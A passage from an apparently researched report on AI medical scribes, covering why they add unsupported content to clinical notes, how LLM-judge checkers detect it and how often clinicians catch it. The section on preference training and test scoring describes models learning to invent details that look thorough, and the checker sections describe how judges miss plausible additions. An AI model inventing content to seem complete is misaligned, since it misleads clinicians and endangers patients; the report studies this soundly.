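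*JYVA at BeTraC* (2026), which describes a system from an October 2026 competition, gives another reason to doubt that headings cause additions. The system writes notes from audio, using a separate query to extract the information for each section of a SOAP note. If headings caused additions, querying one section at a time might make the problem worse. Instead, its notes seemed to contain less invented material than those of the competition's baseline, both in the organisers' assessment with an LLM judge and in the developers' own analysis. The developers say only that the queries "likely" helped, because they did not test them separately from the rest of the design.

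An examination heading could plausibly help the model find an examination in the conversation, but also lead it to make one up if there was none. An average over many consultations would hide the second effect, because most visits include something for every section. A clearer test would use only telephone calls and give the same model each transcript with and without the heading.

### Rewards for looking complete

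After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on preferences. People or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Suppose one draft of Ms Hart's note says "No examination performed" and another says "Neurological examination normal". A rater who hasn't listened to the call may prefer the second because it looks more thorough. If raters often choose this way, the model learns to fill gaps with invented details.

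Tests can create the same incentive without any raters. If a correct answer gets a point and a blank gets nothing, a model that always guesses when uncertain will outscore one that leaves those answers blank, unless wrong answers lose points.

None of the studies of scribes or summaries described so far compares a model before and after preference training, so the evidence is indirect. Part of it is the time careful checking takes. Hegselmann and colleagues report that their medical students needed 12 to 18 minutes to check one short summary. In the machine-written summaries, both students found only 59% of the errors they eventually marked. A rater who spends a minute on each comparison would miss many additions and so couldn't penalise them.

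The same study shows that a popular kind of automatic score rewards a summary for resembling the one a doctor wrote rather than for being faithful to the source. These scores ranked an older model, LED, above both Llama 2 and GPT-4. LED had trained on tens of thousands of the doctors' summaries and closely reproduced their style, including their unsupported content. The medical students preferred GPT-4 on all five qualities they rated, including consistency with the source, so a developer who relied on the automatic score would have chosen the less faithful model.

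Other results don't fit the theory so well. GPT-4, which had been through preference training, made fewer errors than either copy of Llama 2, even though its summaries were about 70% longer. GPT-4 is also more capable, so this doesn't show that preference training reduces additions, but it does show that a summary can look complete without containing many. In tests by Fox and colleagues, LLM judges were much better at noticing added or altered content than missing content, so a scribe trained to satisfy such a judge might omit too much rather than add.

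Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This could help them check a claim against the source, or it could lead them to conclusions that the source doesn't contain. Little evidence shows which effect is stronger. In the study of science summaries, a prompt to work step by step increased the number of broadened conclusions for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but reduced it for LLaMA 3.3 70B. These were ordinary chat models, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason.

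*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) is sceptical of chain of thought, but it covers understanding clinical text in general, not writing notes. Its definition of hallucination also includes both responses that cite a diagnosis missing from the input and responses that get a medical fact wrong. A rise in that measure could therefore come from poor medical knowledge without any increase in additions.

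### Words that nobody spoke

Scribes that work from audio have another source of error. A speech recogniser also produces likely words, so it can turn a noise, a pause or a mumble into fluent text. The language model then receives a transcript in which the invented words look the same as the real ones. A note can be faithful to that transcript and still contain things nobody said.

Several errors in the census seem to have begun this way. A prescribed skin cream called Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine with a similar name. A patient's home temperature reading became an implausible 13.7°C. "Gemzar" seems more likely to be a misheard name than a guessed one. The aspirin allergy is harder to classify because the patient's answer was inaudible. The recogniser may have invented a reply, or the language model may have filled the gap afterwards.

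Fox and colleagues could not separate the two steps, because they compared each finished note with the consultation's reference transcript. Hospitals may have the same difficulty. The US Government Accountability Office reports in its briefing *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that some products don't keep recordings or transcripts. It also found few independent studies of accuracy.

Scribe A received a transcript, while B and C received audio, so comparing them gives some idea of how much speech recognition matters. The table shows the number of findings in nine of the census's clusters. Scribe A wrote 282 notes, about twice as many as each of the others, so equal counts would mean its rate was about half theirs.

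| What the notes contained | Scribe A (transcript) | Scribe B (audio) | Scribe C (audio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented name or sex | 10 | 45 | 38 |
| An examination in a remote consultation | 0 | 11 | 31 |
| A calendar date for "yesterday" or similar | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| An invented or altered symptom detail | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Invented counselling or denials of symptoms | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Unmeasured or garbled vital signs | 0 | 1 | 12 |
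| A planned test recorded as done | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| A withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Scribe A did far better in the first six rows. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the three products write notes, rather than from errors in transcribing the audio. Mistaking a few words would not produce a whole examination, and turning "yesterday" into a date is only possible if the recogniser got "yesterday" right. Testing the same product on both the audio and a clean transcript would settle the question.

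The last three rows show that additions can occur without speech recognition. With a clean transcript, Scribe A still recorded planned tests as done, options as prescriptions and a rejected splint as applied. GPT-4 also added unsupported sentences when Asgari and colleagues gave it transcripts. Removing every recognition error would prevent some dangerous additions, especially in drug names, but many others would remain.

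### Additions by design

Some products add content because their makers want them to. American doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, and a visit pays more if it is longer or involves more complex decisions. Diagnoses also affect payment in some insurance schemes. Software that has processed the whole consultation can easily suggest a higher billing level or another diagnosis.

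Many scribe vendors now offer billing code suggestions, and some promote them as a source of income. Advisory Board (2026) reports that scribes often suggest codes that doctors might not have included themselves. According to HLTH (2026), some products also search the patient's full chart for billable diagnoses that a doctor mentioned but never formally listed, and one vendor advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician.

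The business has moved in this direction as basic note-writing has become cheap. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and coding in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports that vendors that once promised to relieve burnout now also promise to raise revenue. One of its examples is Ambience Healthcare, whose July 2025 funding announcement stressed coding and revenue. The company went further in August 2026 by tying its fees to measurable clinical, operational and financial results, according to *Ambience Healthcare Launches The Ambience Standard* (Pennic, 2026). Some users want these features. Clinicians in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* valued scribes for capturing the wording that payment rules require.

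A product can suggest a code without adding it to the note by showing it separately. The software overreaches when it takes a diagnosis from the patient's chart and enters it in the note as the doctor's conclusion about this visit. An invented examination is different, because no vendor would advertise it as a feature.

#### Have scribes raised bills?

Billing has risen where hospitals use scribes, but the reasons are unclear. Trilliant Health, an analytics company, examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the system. For new patients, it rose by up to about 20 points.

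These figures are weak evidence about scribes. The analysis had no comparison group of systems without scribes, and the period it covered began years before scribes became widespread. The 2021 change in billing rules also fell in the middle of that period. Trilliant Health had also found a national rise at doctors' offices, where one of the higher billing codes went from 38.5% of visits in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. Trilliant Health concludes that more thorough documentation is a likelier explanation than fraud.

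*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted a scribe with colleagues who did not. Each week, adopters generated 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to price doctors' services, and saw 0.8 more patients. The extra visits would raise the RVU total even if doctors billed each visit as before. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* (Becker's Physician Leadership) values the RVU gain at $3,044 per doctor per year. The UCSF study could not determine how much of the gain came from extra care and how much from changes in documentation or coding. The adopters had also volunteered to use the scribe early, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

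Insurers rejected the adopters' claims no more often than other doctors' claims. UCSF suggests that the scribes' notes therefore met insurers' standards. This is reassuring evidence that the notes justified the bills, but it doesn't show that the notes were true, because an insurer that compares a bill with the note cannot tell whether the software invented part of the note.

McLeod Health, a hospital system, attributes its gain more directly to coding. It earned an extra $1,004 per clinician per month with Suki's scribe, and HIT Consultant links the increase to a change in the levels at which doctors billed visits. But in an earlier evaluation by the non-profit Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), two systems reported higher billing and others saw no effect, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI*.

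In January 2026, PHTI brought together hospitals, insurers, investors and technology companies. Axios reports that insurers and providers in the group agreed that billing had intensified, particularly during 2025. PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, later told Advisory Board what participants had said in private, and concluded that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". The agreement is informative because hospitals have little to gain from admitting the increase, but the group's view of the cause is still an opinion.

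Insurers and hospitals disagree about whether AI coding tools raise health costs. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that a study by the insurer association Blue Cross Blue Shield estimated that AI-assisted coding had raised costs by $942 million through 2025. That figure covers hospital coding tools in general, not just scribes. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an ageing population. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system. Both sides have money at stake. In July, the US Government Accountability Office described the overall effect on spending as uncertain, and researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are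 now studying the question nationally.

#### What higher bills reveal about additions

Even if scribes raise bills, they may not be adding anything false. Suppose a doctor adjusts three medicines in a visit but would have written down only one. A scribe that records all three corrects an omission, and the visit may properly qualify for a higher payment. If the doctor only discussed a choice between two medicines and the scribe records both as prescribed, the bill could also rise, but because the note includes something that didn't happen. The billing studies used claims, which look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the notes behind the extra revenue with recordings of the visits.

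A financial incentive could also increase unintended additions. A vendor whose income depends on fuller notes might adjust its prompts to produce more detail. If the vendor tracks revenue but not faithfulness, it won't notice that some of the detail is invented. None of the evidence on billing shows that this has happened.

Many additions, such as an invented patient name or start date for a pain, also earn the scribe's owner no money. Scribe A tends to drop diagnoses, which would, if anything, reduce payment. GPT-4 added content in research experiments where nobody was billing. Money can explain why vendors build features that suggest diagnoses, but it is a poor explanation for the invented details.

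### How well has each cause been tested?

Noisy training examples are the explanation with the best experimental support, because Hegselmann and colleagues changed only the examples. Their result comes from 20 cases and a model released in 2023, so it shows that noisy examples can cause additions, but not how much they contribute to those made by today's scribes.

The evidence that prior knowledge causes additions comes from comparisons between models and from the plausibility of the errors. Prior knowledge is probably the broadest cause, because it applies to any language model and explains additions in news and science as well as medicine. It may also underlie some of the other causes. A heading or a noisy example makes an addition more likely, but the content usually comes from what the model has learned about typical patients.

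Template pressure would explain the invented examinations well, but no experiment has isolated its effect, and the competition result suggests that sections can also help. Preference training is a plausible but unproven cause of additions in summaries. Speech recognition almost certainly causes some wrong names and numbers, but additions also occur without it. Some additions are known to be by design, because vendors advertise their coding features. It is unknown whether the same commercial pressure also causes unintended additions.

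## Can automatic checkers find the additions?

A hospital can use a second program to compare each draft note with its transcript before the clinician signs. In tests, such checkers catch most of the serious additions that researchers plant in otherwise correct notes. They probably have more trouble with additions that sound right. When additions are rare, even an accurate checker can raise more false alarms than real ones.

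### Checking one claim at a time

The standard method has four steps:

1. Split the output into claims that each state one thing.
2. For each claim, retrieve the passages of the source most likely to bear on it.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Report the share of claims that the source supports.

The result is a simple fraction:

supported share = supported claims ÷ all claims in the output

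Ms Hart's draft note splits into 16 claims. Four are in the first sentence, which gives the side, duration and frequency of the headaches and when they usually end. The table shows what a checker might retrieve for seven of the 16.

| Claim in the draft | Closest passage in the call | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes ibuprofen 400 mg when a headache starts | She takes two 200 mg tablets when one starts | Yes |
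| No visual disturbance | Her eyesight has been fine | Yes |
| Sensitive to light during attacks | She goes to bed with the curtains shut | No |
| Neurological examination normal | None | No |
| Migraine | It is too early to tell what is causing the headaches | No |
| Blood test taken | The doctor would like her to come in next week for a blood test | No |
| Advised to cut down on caffeine | None | No |

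The call supports the other nine claims, so the score is 11 ÷ 16, or 69%.

That number depends on how the checker splits the draft into claims. If it treats the first sentence as a single claim, the draft has 13 claims, eight of them supported, and scores 62%. The score also depends on what counts as support. A checker that accepted the light sensitivity and the migraine as reasonable inferences would count 13 of 16 claims as supported, or 81%.

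The score gives every claim the same weight, so the caffeine advice lowers it as much as the invented examination does. It also ignores omissions, because the formula only counts claims that are in the note. The draft leaves out the doctor's remark that it was too early to name a cause, but this doesn't lower the score. A note containing only "Headache diary" would score 100%.

### Errors in the checking itself

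Some checkers use the transcript only indirectly. *Beyond Literal Summarization* first turns the transcript into a list of facts, and the judge then compares each claim with the list. But the list is a kind of summary, so it can contain additions too.

Fox and colleagues ran into this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion study to their census. They had a language model list the facts in each consultation. For 19 of the 57 British recordings, the list still had material errors after a round of corrections. One cause was that the model had turned garbled speech into definite facts, an error a checker is supposed to catch. They reduced the number of failures to four by rewriting the prompt, removing a misleading header from the transcripts and deleting some disputed entries.

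Splitting a note into claims can also hide an addition. Suppose a patient describes a red rash on the forearm over the telephone and the scribe lists it under Objective. Taken alone, the claim "red rash on the forearm" matches what the patient said. It is an addition only because the heading presents the rash as something the doctor observed. To catch it, the checker has to include the heading's meaning in the claim, as in "examination showed a red rash on the forearm".

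The more lenient judge in *Beyond Literal Summarization* makes this harder because it must accept a claim if the evidence appears anywhere in the facts, whichever section of the note the claim is in. This rule is sensible when a warning in the Plan rests on an allergy listed under Subjective. But it could also let a patient's home temperature reading pass as a measured vital sign, which is one of the errors the census found.

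### Entailment classifiers and LLM judges

The third step, deciding whether a passage supports a claim, is the hardest, and there are two main tools for it.

An entailment classifier is a model trained on pairs of short texts that people have labelled according to whether the first text makes the second true, contradicts it or does neither. For "the doctor would like her to come in next week for a blood test" and "blood test taken", the classifier should not label the second text as made true by the first. These classifiers are usually small and cheap to run, and they normally give the same answer every time. But their labels depend on the examples they were trained on. A classifier trained on everyday sentences may not match "postprandial" with "after a meal", and users cannot give it a hospital's documentation rules as instructions.

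An LLM judge can follow such rules because its instructions are written in ordinary language. It can also match different medical terms for the same thing, such as Zestril and lisinopril, which are the same drug. But its verdicts depend heavily on those instructions, as the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% in Augnito's experiment showed. They also vary somewhat between runs. When Fox and colleagues ran the same judges on the same notes three times, the verdicts matched about 93% of the time.

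It is unclear which tool works better on clinical notes. Fox and colleagues trace their method partly to entailment-based measures, but all 18 checkers they tested were LLM judges, so the accuracy figures below do not measure how well classifiers perform.

One of the most encouraging results comes from Chung and colleagues (2026), who tested an AI checker on summaries of hospital stays written by a language model. The checker judged each statement with access to the patient's record. According to Fox and colleagues, its best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%).

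*VeriFact* (2025), which appears to be an earlier report on the same system, suggests that this accuracy depends heavily on how much of the record the checker retrieves. The test covered summaries for 100 patients, and the checker gave each statement one of three labels. In one set-up that treated each sentence as a claim, the checker agreed with the reference labels on 70.2% of claims when it retrieved five items from the record, and on 90.1% when it retrieved 50. A checker that retrieves too little of the source will reject true statements because it lacks the evidence for them.

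A consultation transcript is much shorter than a hospital record, so a judge can usually read all of it and skip retrieval, which should make a scribe's note easier to check. But the note may also be harder to check, because a patient may mention something only once and in passing, whereas a hospital record often repeats the same fact in several places.

The 93.2% agreement is also slightly optimistic because it comes from the best of several configurations. A bigger problem is that agreement measures both accepting supported statements and catching unsupported ones, and a hospital looking for additions mainly needs a checker that catches unsupported ones.

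### When most claims are true

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 20 (2%) are unsupported. It flags 90% of the unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the supported ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Supported claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 18 of the 20 additions but raises 49 false alarms, so 27% of its 67 flags are correct. If each note contains 25 claims, the 1,000 claims come from 40 notes, and a clinician would see an average of 1.7 flags per note.

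This checker classifies 949 of the 1,000 claims correctly, or 94.9%. A checker that passed every claim would classify 98% correctly but find no additions. So we can't tell from an overall agreement figure like 93.2% how well a checker finds additions unless we also know how many of the statements were unsupported.

The easiest way to improve this checker is to reduce its false alarms. With a specificity of 99%, it would raise about ten false alarms instead of 49, and nearly two-thirds of its flags would be correct. With perfect sensitivity, it would catch only two more additions.

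A larger share of flags is correct if the checker flags whole notes instead of single claims, because additions affect a much larger share of notes than of claims. Suppose that 30 of 100 notes contain an addition, and that a checker flags 90% of those notes and 5% of the others. It would flag 27 notes correctly and three or four wrongly. But the clinician would then have to search each flagged note for the addition, unless the checker also identified the claim.

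### Added content and missing content

The companion study measured detection and false alarms separately. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had a clinician's note, corrected by a language model against the transcript, and a copy of that corrected note with one planted error. The error was an addition or alteration in 202 pairs and an omission in 298. They tested the judges without five of the omission pairs because they had already used those consultations to develop prompts.

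The main test used eight versions of a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers used one answer or combined eight.

The first measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its correct counterpart, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The eight versions reached 79% to 94% when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

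A hospital has no matching correct note to compare a draft with, so the more practical measure is how often a judge flags a note shown by itself. The table shows this rate for two of the eight versions, each run on GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Judge | Notes with added or altered content flagged | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, unsupported content only, yes or no | 84.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
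| GPT-5.4, missing content too, score | 58.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, unsupported content only, yes or no | 92.6% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, missing content too, score | 90.9% | 19.9% | 2.1% |

Gemini caught more than nine in ten of the planted additions and alterations and rarely flagged a correct note. GPT-5.4 was worse, and its two versions differed by 25 percentage points. Part of the gap between the models may come from their settings, because GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning and users can't turn Gemini's reasoning off completely.

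These are good results for additions, but the test was probably easier than real use. Nearly all the planted additions and alterations were critical, in the same sense as in the census, and each flawed note had only one error in an otherwise carefully corrected text.

Fox and colleagues checked this with MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors. The best of the eight GPT-5.4 versions found 51.3% of the errors when its threshold was set to flag 10% of the correct texts. When it compared each flawed text with its corrected version, it picked out the flawed one 83% of the time, down from 94% on the planted errors. MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge had to recognise wrong statements from medical knowledge alone. The test is therefore a poor substitute for checking a note against its source, but it suggests that planted errors are easier to spot than errors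 labelled by physicians.

### What recovered the missed omissions

Omissions are harder for a judge to detect than additions because they leave no sentence to compare with the transcript. Asking the judge to look for missing content, collecting eight answers and rewriting the prompt all failed to make detection useful. Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways.

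The first system worked in separate steps. One model listed the facts without seeing the note, another removed weak entries and graded the rest by importance, and a third checked whether the note contained each fact. The system flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, flagged 2.7% of the correct ones, and cost about 45 cents per note.

The second was a single long prompt, written by a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score best. It told the judge to list the facts, check each one against the note, and then check the note against the transcript. The prompt was of little use at first, because the judge had to answer without reasoning first. When it could reason before answering, it caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of the correct ones, for about five cents per note. Both methods missed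 most omissions.

The first method also got worse at finding additions. It scores a note by how many of the transcript's facts it covers, and an invented fact doesn't lower that score. In a small test with ten invented facts, it usually scored the note with the invention above the correct one. The single prompt avoided this problem because it checked the note against the transcript as well as the transcript against the note. It correctly ranked 98% of the pairs with added or altered content. A hospital that wants to find both omissions and additions needs both checks, whether in one prompt or in two programs.

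### From planted errors to real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran three of their checkers on 261 notes from the census, 174 of which had no confirmed error of any kind. All three flagged a larger share of those 174 notes than of the correct notes in the planted test. The share rose from 6.5% to 9.8% for the best of the eight ordinary judges, from 2.7% to 22.4% for the step-by-step system, and from 6.2% to 44.2% for the single prompt.

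Some of these flags were probably correct, because the census panel dismissed any arguable fault and so may have excused real ones in some of the 174 notes. Real notes also leave out more than the corrected notes did, and the two newer methods checked for omissions.

Still, a hospital can't assume that a threshold that works on carefully corrected notes will work on its own notes. The single prompt flagged between 30% and 71% of the notes without a confirmed error, depending on which scribe had written them. A hospital would have to set the threshold using a sample of its own notes that people had checked, and might have to reset it if it changed scribes. This test looked at omissions, so it doesn't show how many additions in real notes the checkers would have caught.

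### Additions that sound right

The census gives some idea of which additions cause trouble, because its panel upheld suspected errors of some types much more often than others.

| Suspected error | Suspected cases | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 39 | 10.7% |
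| Patient's history recorded as an examination finding | 225 | 18 | 8.0% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

These percentages are shares of suspected cases that the panel upheld, not detection rates. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but nobody knows how many fabrications the search missed, and some of the suspicions the panel rejected may have been correct. Measuring a detection rate requires a set of known errors, as in the companion study.

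The figure for hardened plans may be low partly because the search raised weak suspicions. But the panel probably also excused some real errors, since the lenient reviewer upheld many more. To decide whether a plan was hardened, a reviewer has to judge how firmly the speaker meant it.

Adding a second judge doesn't remove the difficulty. The panel's first two reviewers agreed on 86.2% of the suspected errors, but both rejected most of them, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 (1 is perfect), which implies that they would have agreed on about 75% by chance alone.

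#### Plausible diagnoses

Some judges have explicit instructions about unstated diagnoses. The companion study includes the full prompt for a judge that Composo, the company behind the census, uses commercially. The judge must flag "substantive over-reach", defined as a conclusion or detail that "goes beyond what the transcript supports in a way that changes clinical meaning".

In the prompt's example, a patient has had chest pain for perhaps a year, and the doctor orders a heart tracing and a stress test. The note says that the patient has stable angina. The judge should flag this, because the doctor ordered the tests to find out whether the patient has angina.

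This definition depends on whether the transcript supports the conclusion, so it differs from overreach in the sense of making a judgement that belongs to the user. The prompt also has a large exception for conclusions that follow directly from stated facts and that any clinician reading the note would also reach. Ms Hart's "Migraine" should still be flagged, because her doctor said it was too early to tell. If the doctor had said nothing about the cause, the judge could reasonably decide that migraine follows from the symptoms, and so pass a diagnosis that the doctor had not made.

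The prompt also allows stock phrases. If the doctor asked about the patient's general health, the judge is not meant to count "denies fevers, chills, weight changes" as an error. Clinicians do write this way, but the census counted denials of symptoms nobody had asked about as additions, so a judge using this prompt will probably miss some of them.

#### Hedged possibilities

If Ms Hart's note said "possible migraine" instead of "migraine", the claim would be harder to refute, because almost any set of symptoms is compatible with several diagnoses. Nothing in the call rules migraine out, so a checker that tests whether the claim is consistent with the source would pass it.

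But a colleague who reads "possible migraine" in the Assessment section will conclude that the doctor suspected migraine, when the doctor never mentioned it. To catch this, the checker would have to test a different claim, such as "the doctor considered migraine". The same change would help with recommendations. "Consider a referral to a neurologist" may be sound advice and hard to call false, but "the doctor suggested a referral" is easy to check.

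#### Hardened plans

A hardened plan uses words that are in the source. For "blood test taken", the retrieval step correctly finds the passage in Ms Hart's call that mentions a blood test, and the only difference is that the doctor was talking about next week. A checker that relies on shared words will find a close match, and one that compares meanings has to detect the difference in tense.

Withdrawn decisions, like the thumb splint in the census, can be harder still. If the checker retrieves only the sentence in which the clinician proposed the splint and misses the withdrawal in the next sentence, the claim that the splint was applied looks well supported. For a short consultation, giving the judge the whole transcript would solve this retrieval problem, but the judge would still have to recognise the change of mind.

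The companion study reports detection rates for added and altered content together, so it doesn't show how well its judges detect any of these three kinds of addition. The note pairs are public, so other researchers could sort them by type and measure the detection rate for each. They would probably have to write new pairs for hedged diagnoses and unrequested advice, since nearly all of the existing additions and alterations are serious errors.

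## Do the people who sign the notes catch the additions, and what follows if they do not?

With or without an automatic checker, a clinician has to sign the note. Fox and colleagues call this signature the usual reassurance about AI scribes, and the consultant Will Falk offered it in reply to Ontario's audit. The signature is a safeguard only if clinicians notice what the software has added. When the University of California, Davis asked doctors to look for errors, they found the invented diabetes and the unplanned aspirin. But no published study appears to have measured how often clinicians catch a diagnosis that a scribe added to a note.

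To measure this, researchers would need the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same visits to list the additions in each draft and count how many remained in the signed note. For diagnoses, they would also have to ask the doctor for her own conclusion before she saw the draft. If Ms Hart's doctor signs a note containing the word "Migraine", she may have overlooked it, or she may have read it and agreed. Studies of real notes often include only the draft and the signed version.

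### Three minutes to correct a summary

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at New York University that tested what doctors miss when they edit summaries in a hurry. It used two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's own doctors and one by a language model. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) read the patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing who or what had written it. Eight senior doctors, who didn't know the origin of the summaries either, compared the edited versions, with two doctors judging each pair.

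In 129 of the 200 comparisons, the senior doctors judged the two summaries equally free of invented or mistaken content. They preferred the human summary on this point in 52 (26%) and the AI summary in 19 (9.5%). The difference was usually slight, but it favoured the human summaries more often than chance would explain. The edited AI summaries, however, were more complete.

Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead busy clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. Nobody planted errors or counted them before the editing began, so we can't tell what share of them the residents caught. The AI drafts may have started with many more errors, most of which the residents removed. The residents also hadn't treated these patients, so they couldn't rely on memory as a doctor checking her own visit can. The senior doctors traced many of the errors to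 awkward wording and events in the wrong order, which are different problems from an added diagnosis. The tool used 2023 models that had to work from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events.

A trial in cardiology was more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from an AI assistant called AMIE. They usually recognised its hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the assistant made fewer errors overall. But these doctors were assessing the assistant's responses for a study, which gave them a prompt to look for errors that a doctor signing her twentieth note of the day doesn't have.

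### How much do clinicians change?

Several hospitals have compared drafts with signed notes or asked clinicians how much they changed the drafts. The table includes figures from the Davis pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the Hawaii pilot that Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, and *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. The Hawaii figures are the clinicians' own estimates.

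| Setting | Notes | What clinicians changed |
|---|---|---|
| Davis clinics | 960 | Median of 9.0% of words; no edits in 14.9% of notes |
| Hawaii clinics | 494 | Less than a quarter of the text in 83.6% of notes; no edits in 21.1% |
| Emergency department | 248 | Median of 50 words added and none deleted per note |

Doctors in the Davis pilot left 15% of notes unedited. They found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, so a doctor who checked every word could reasonably have left 15% alone. A commentary in Medical Economics treats the unedited notes as a sign that doctors are tempted to stop checking, which may be right, but the 15% figure doesn't show it.

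The differences between doctors are more worrying. At Davis, one doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this, since ear, nose and throat doctors edited more than family doctors. But *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that specialty did not fully explain the variation between clinicians, and that a small group edited very little. Some of them may get unusually good drafts, and others may not be reading their drafts closely. A hospital could find out which by checking a sample of their notes against the recordings.

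Deletions matter most here, because clinicians usually have to delete or reword an addition to remove it. In the emergency department, clinicians deleted nothing from at least half of the notes. Any additions in those notes stayed in, unless the clinician reversed their meaning by inserting a word such as "not". The clinicians may still have caught every addition. If three in ten drafts contained one, they could have removed them all and still left most notes without a deletion.

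#### Diagnoses and certainty

Clinicians do correct diagnoses in AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edits from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these edits, 25.9% involved a diagnosis and 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded. One clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin, to a suspected drug rash, in line with a negative test. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", or made clear that they were still investigating a condition the draft treated as established.

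A careful reviewer would make these corrections to a hardened statement. But the sample contained only edited notes, and Guo and colleagues had no recordings, so they couldn't tell whether a changed diagnosis corrected the scribe or reflected the doctor's second thoughts, or count the errors that clinicians missed.

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), looked only at hedging words, such as "may" and "likely". It compared 62,811 sections of draft notes with the final versions. Clinicians' rewording introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed it entirely in 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

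Rewording made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. This modest tendency fits the idea that scribes overstate certainty and doctors tone it down. In 89.5% of the sections, clinicians made no hedging-related change to the text they reworded. Without the recordings, we can't tell how many of those sections needed such a change because they stated a plan or diagnosis more firmly than the conversation supported.

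#### Additions by the clinician

Unsupported text in a signed note may also come from the person who signed it. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 visits documented with a scribe made by Abridge, where several of them worked. They estimate that in over 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added something that the model's input didn't support. These additions are often legitimate, because the clinician may have seen a test result or examined the patient without speaking.

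Researchers therefore need the draft as well as the signed note and the transcript, or they would blame the software for some of the doctor's own entries. Developers also have to be careful when training models on these edits. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated edits without filtering them, the models produced more unsupported content, much as Llama 2 did after training on doctors' hospital summaries.

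### How long does a review take?

Harvey and colleagues found that doctors who used the scribe for at least 60% of their visits spent an average of 5.63 minutes per appointment on notes, down from 7.14. Their notes averaged 6,121 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. The emergency department study's estimate of reading time implies a speed of about 240 words a minute, so reading one of these notes would take a little over four minutes. That leaves less than a minute and a half for corrections and any other writing.

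This estimate is rough because a note may include a medicine list or old results that the doctor has no need to reread, and doctors may skim familiar phrases. A doctor who skims, though, could miss an addition such as "Neurological examination normal".

Other measurements of time differ:

- In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.
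- *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes by 164 emergency clinicians who sometimes used a scribe and sometimes didn't. Median editing time was 19.2 minutes with the scribe and 18.4 without, and the difference wasn't significant.
- *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 doctors. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with the scribe Nabla compared with usual practice, but Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference, according to HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout*.

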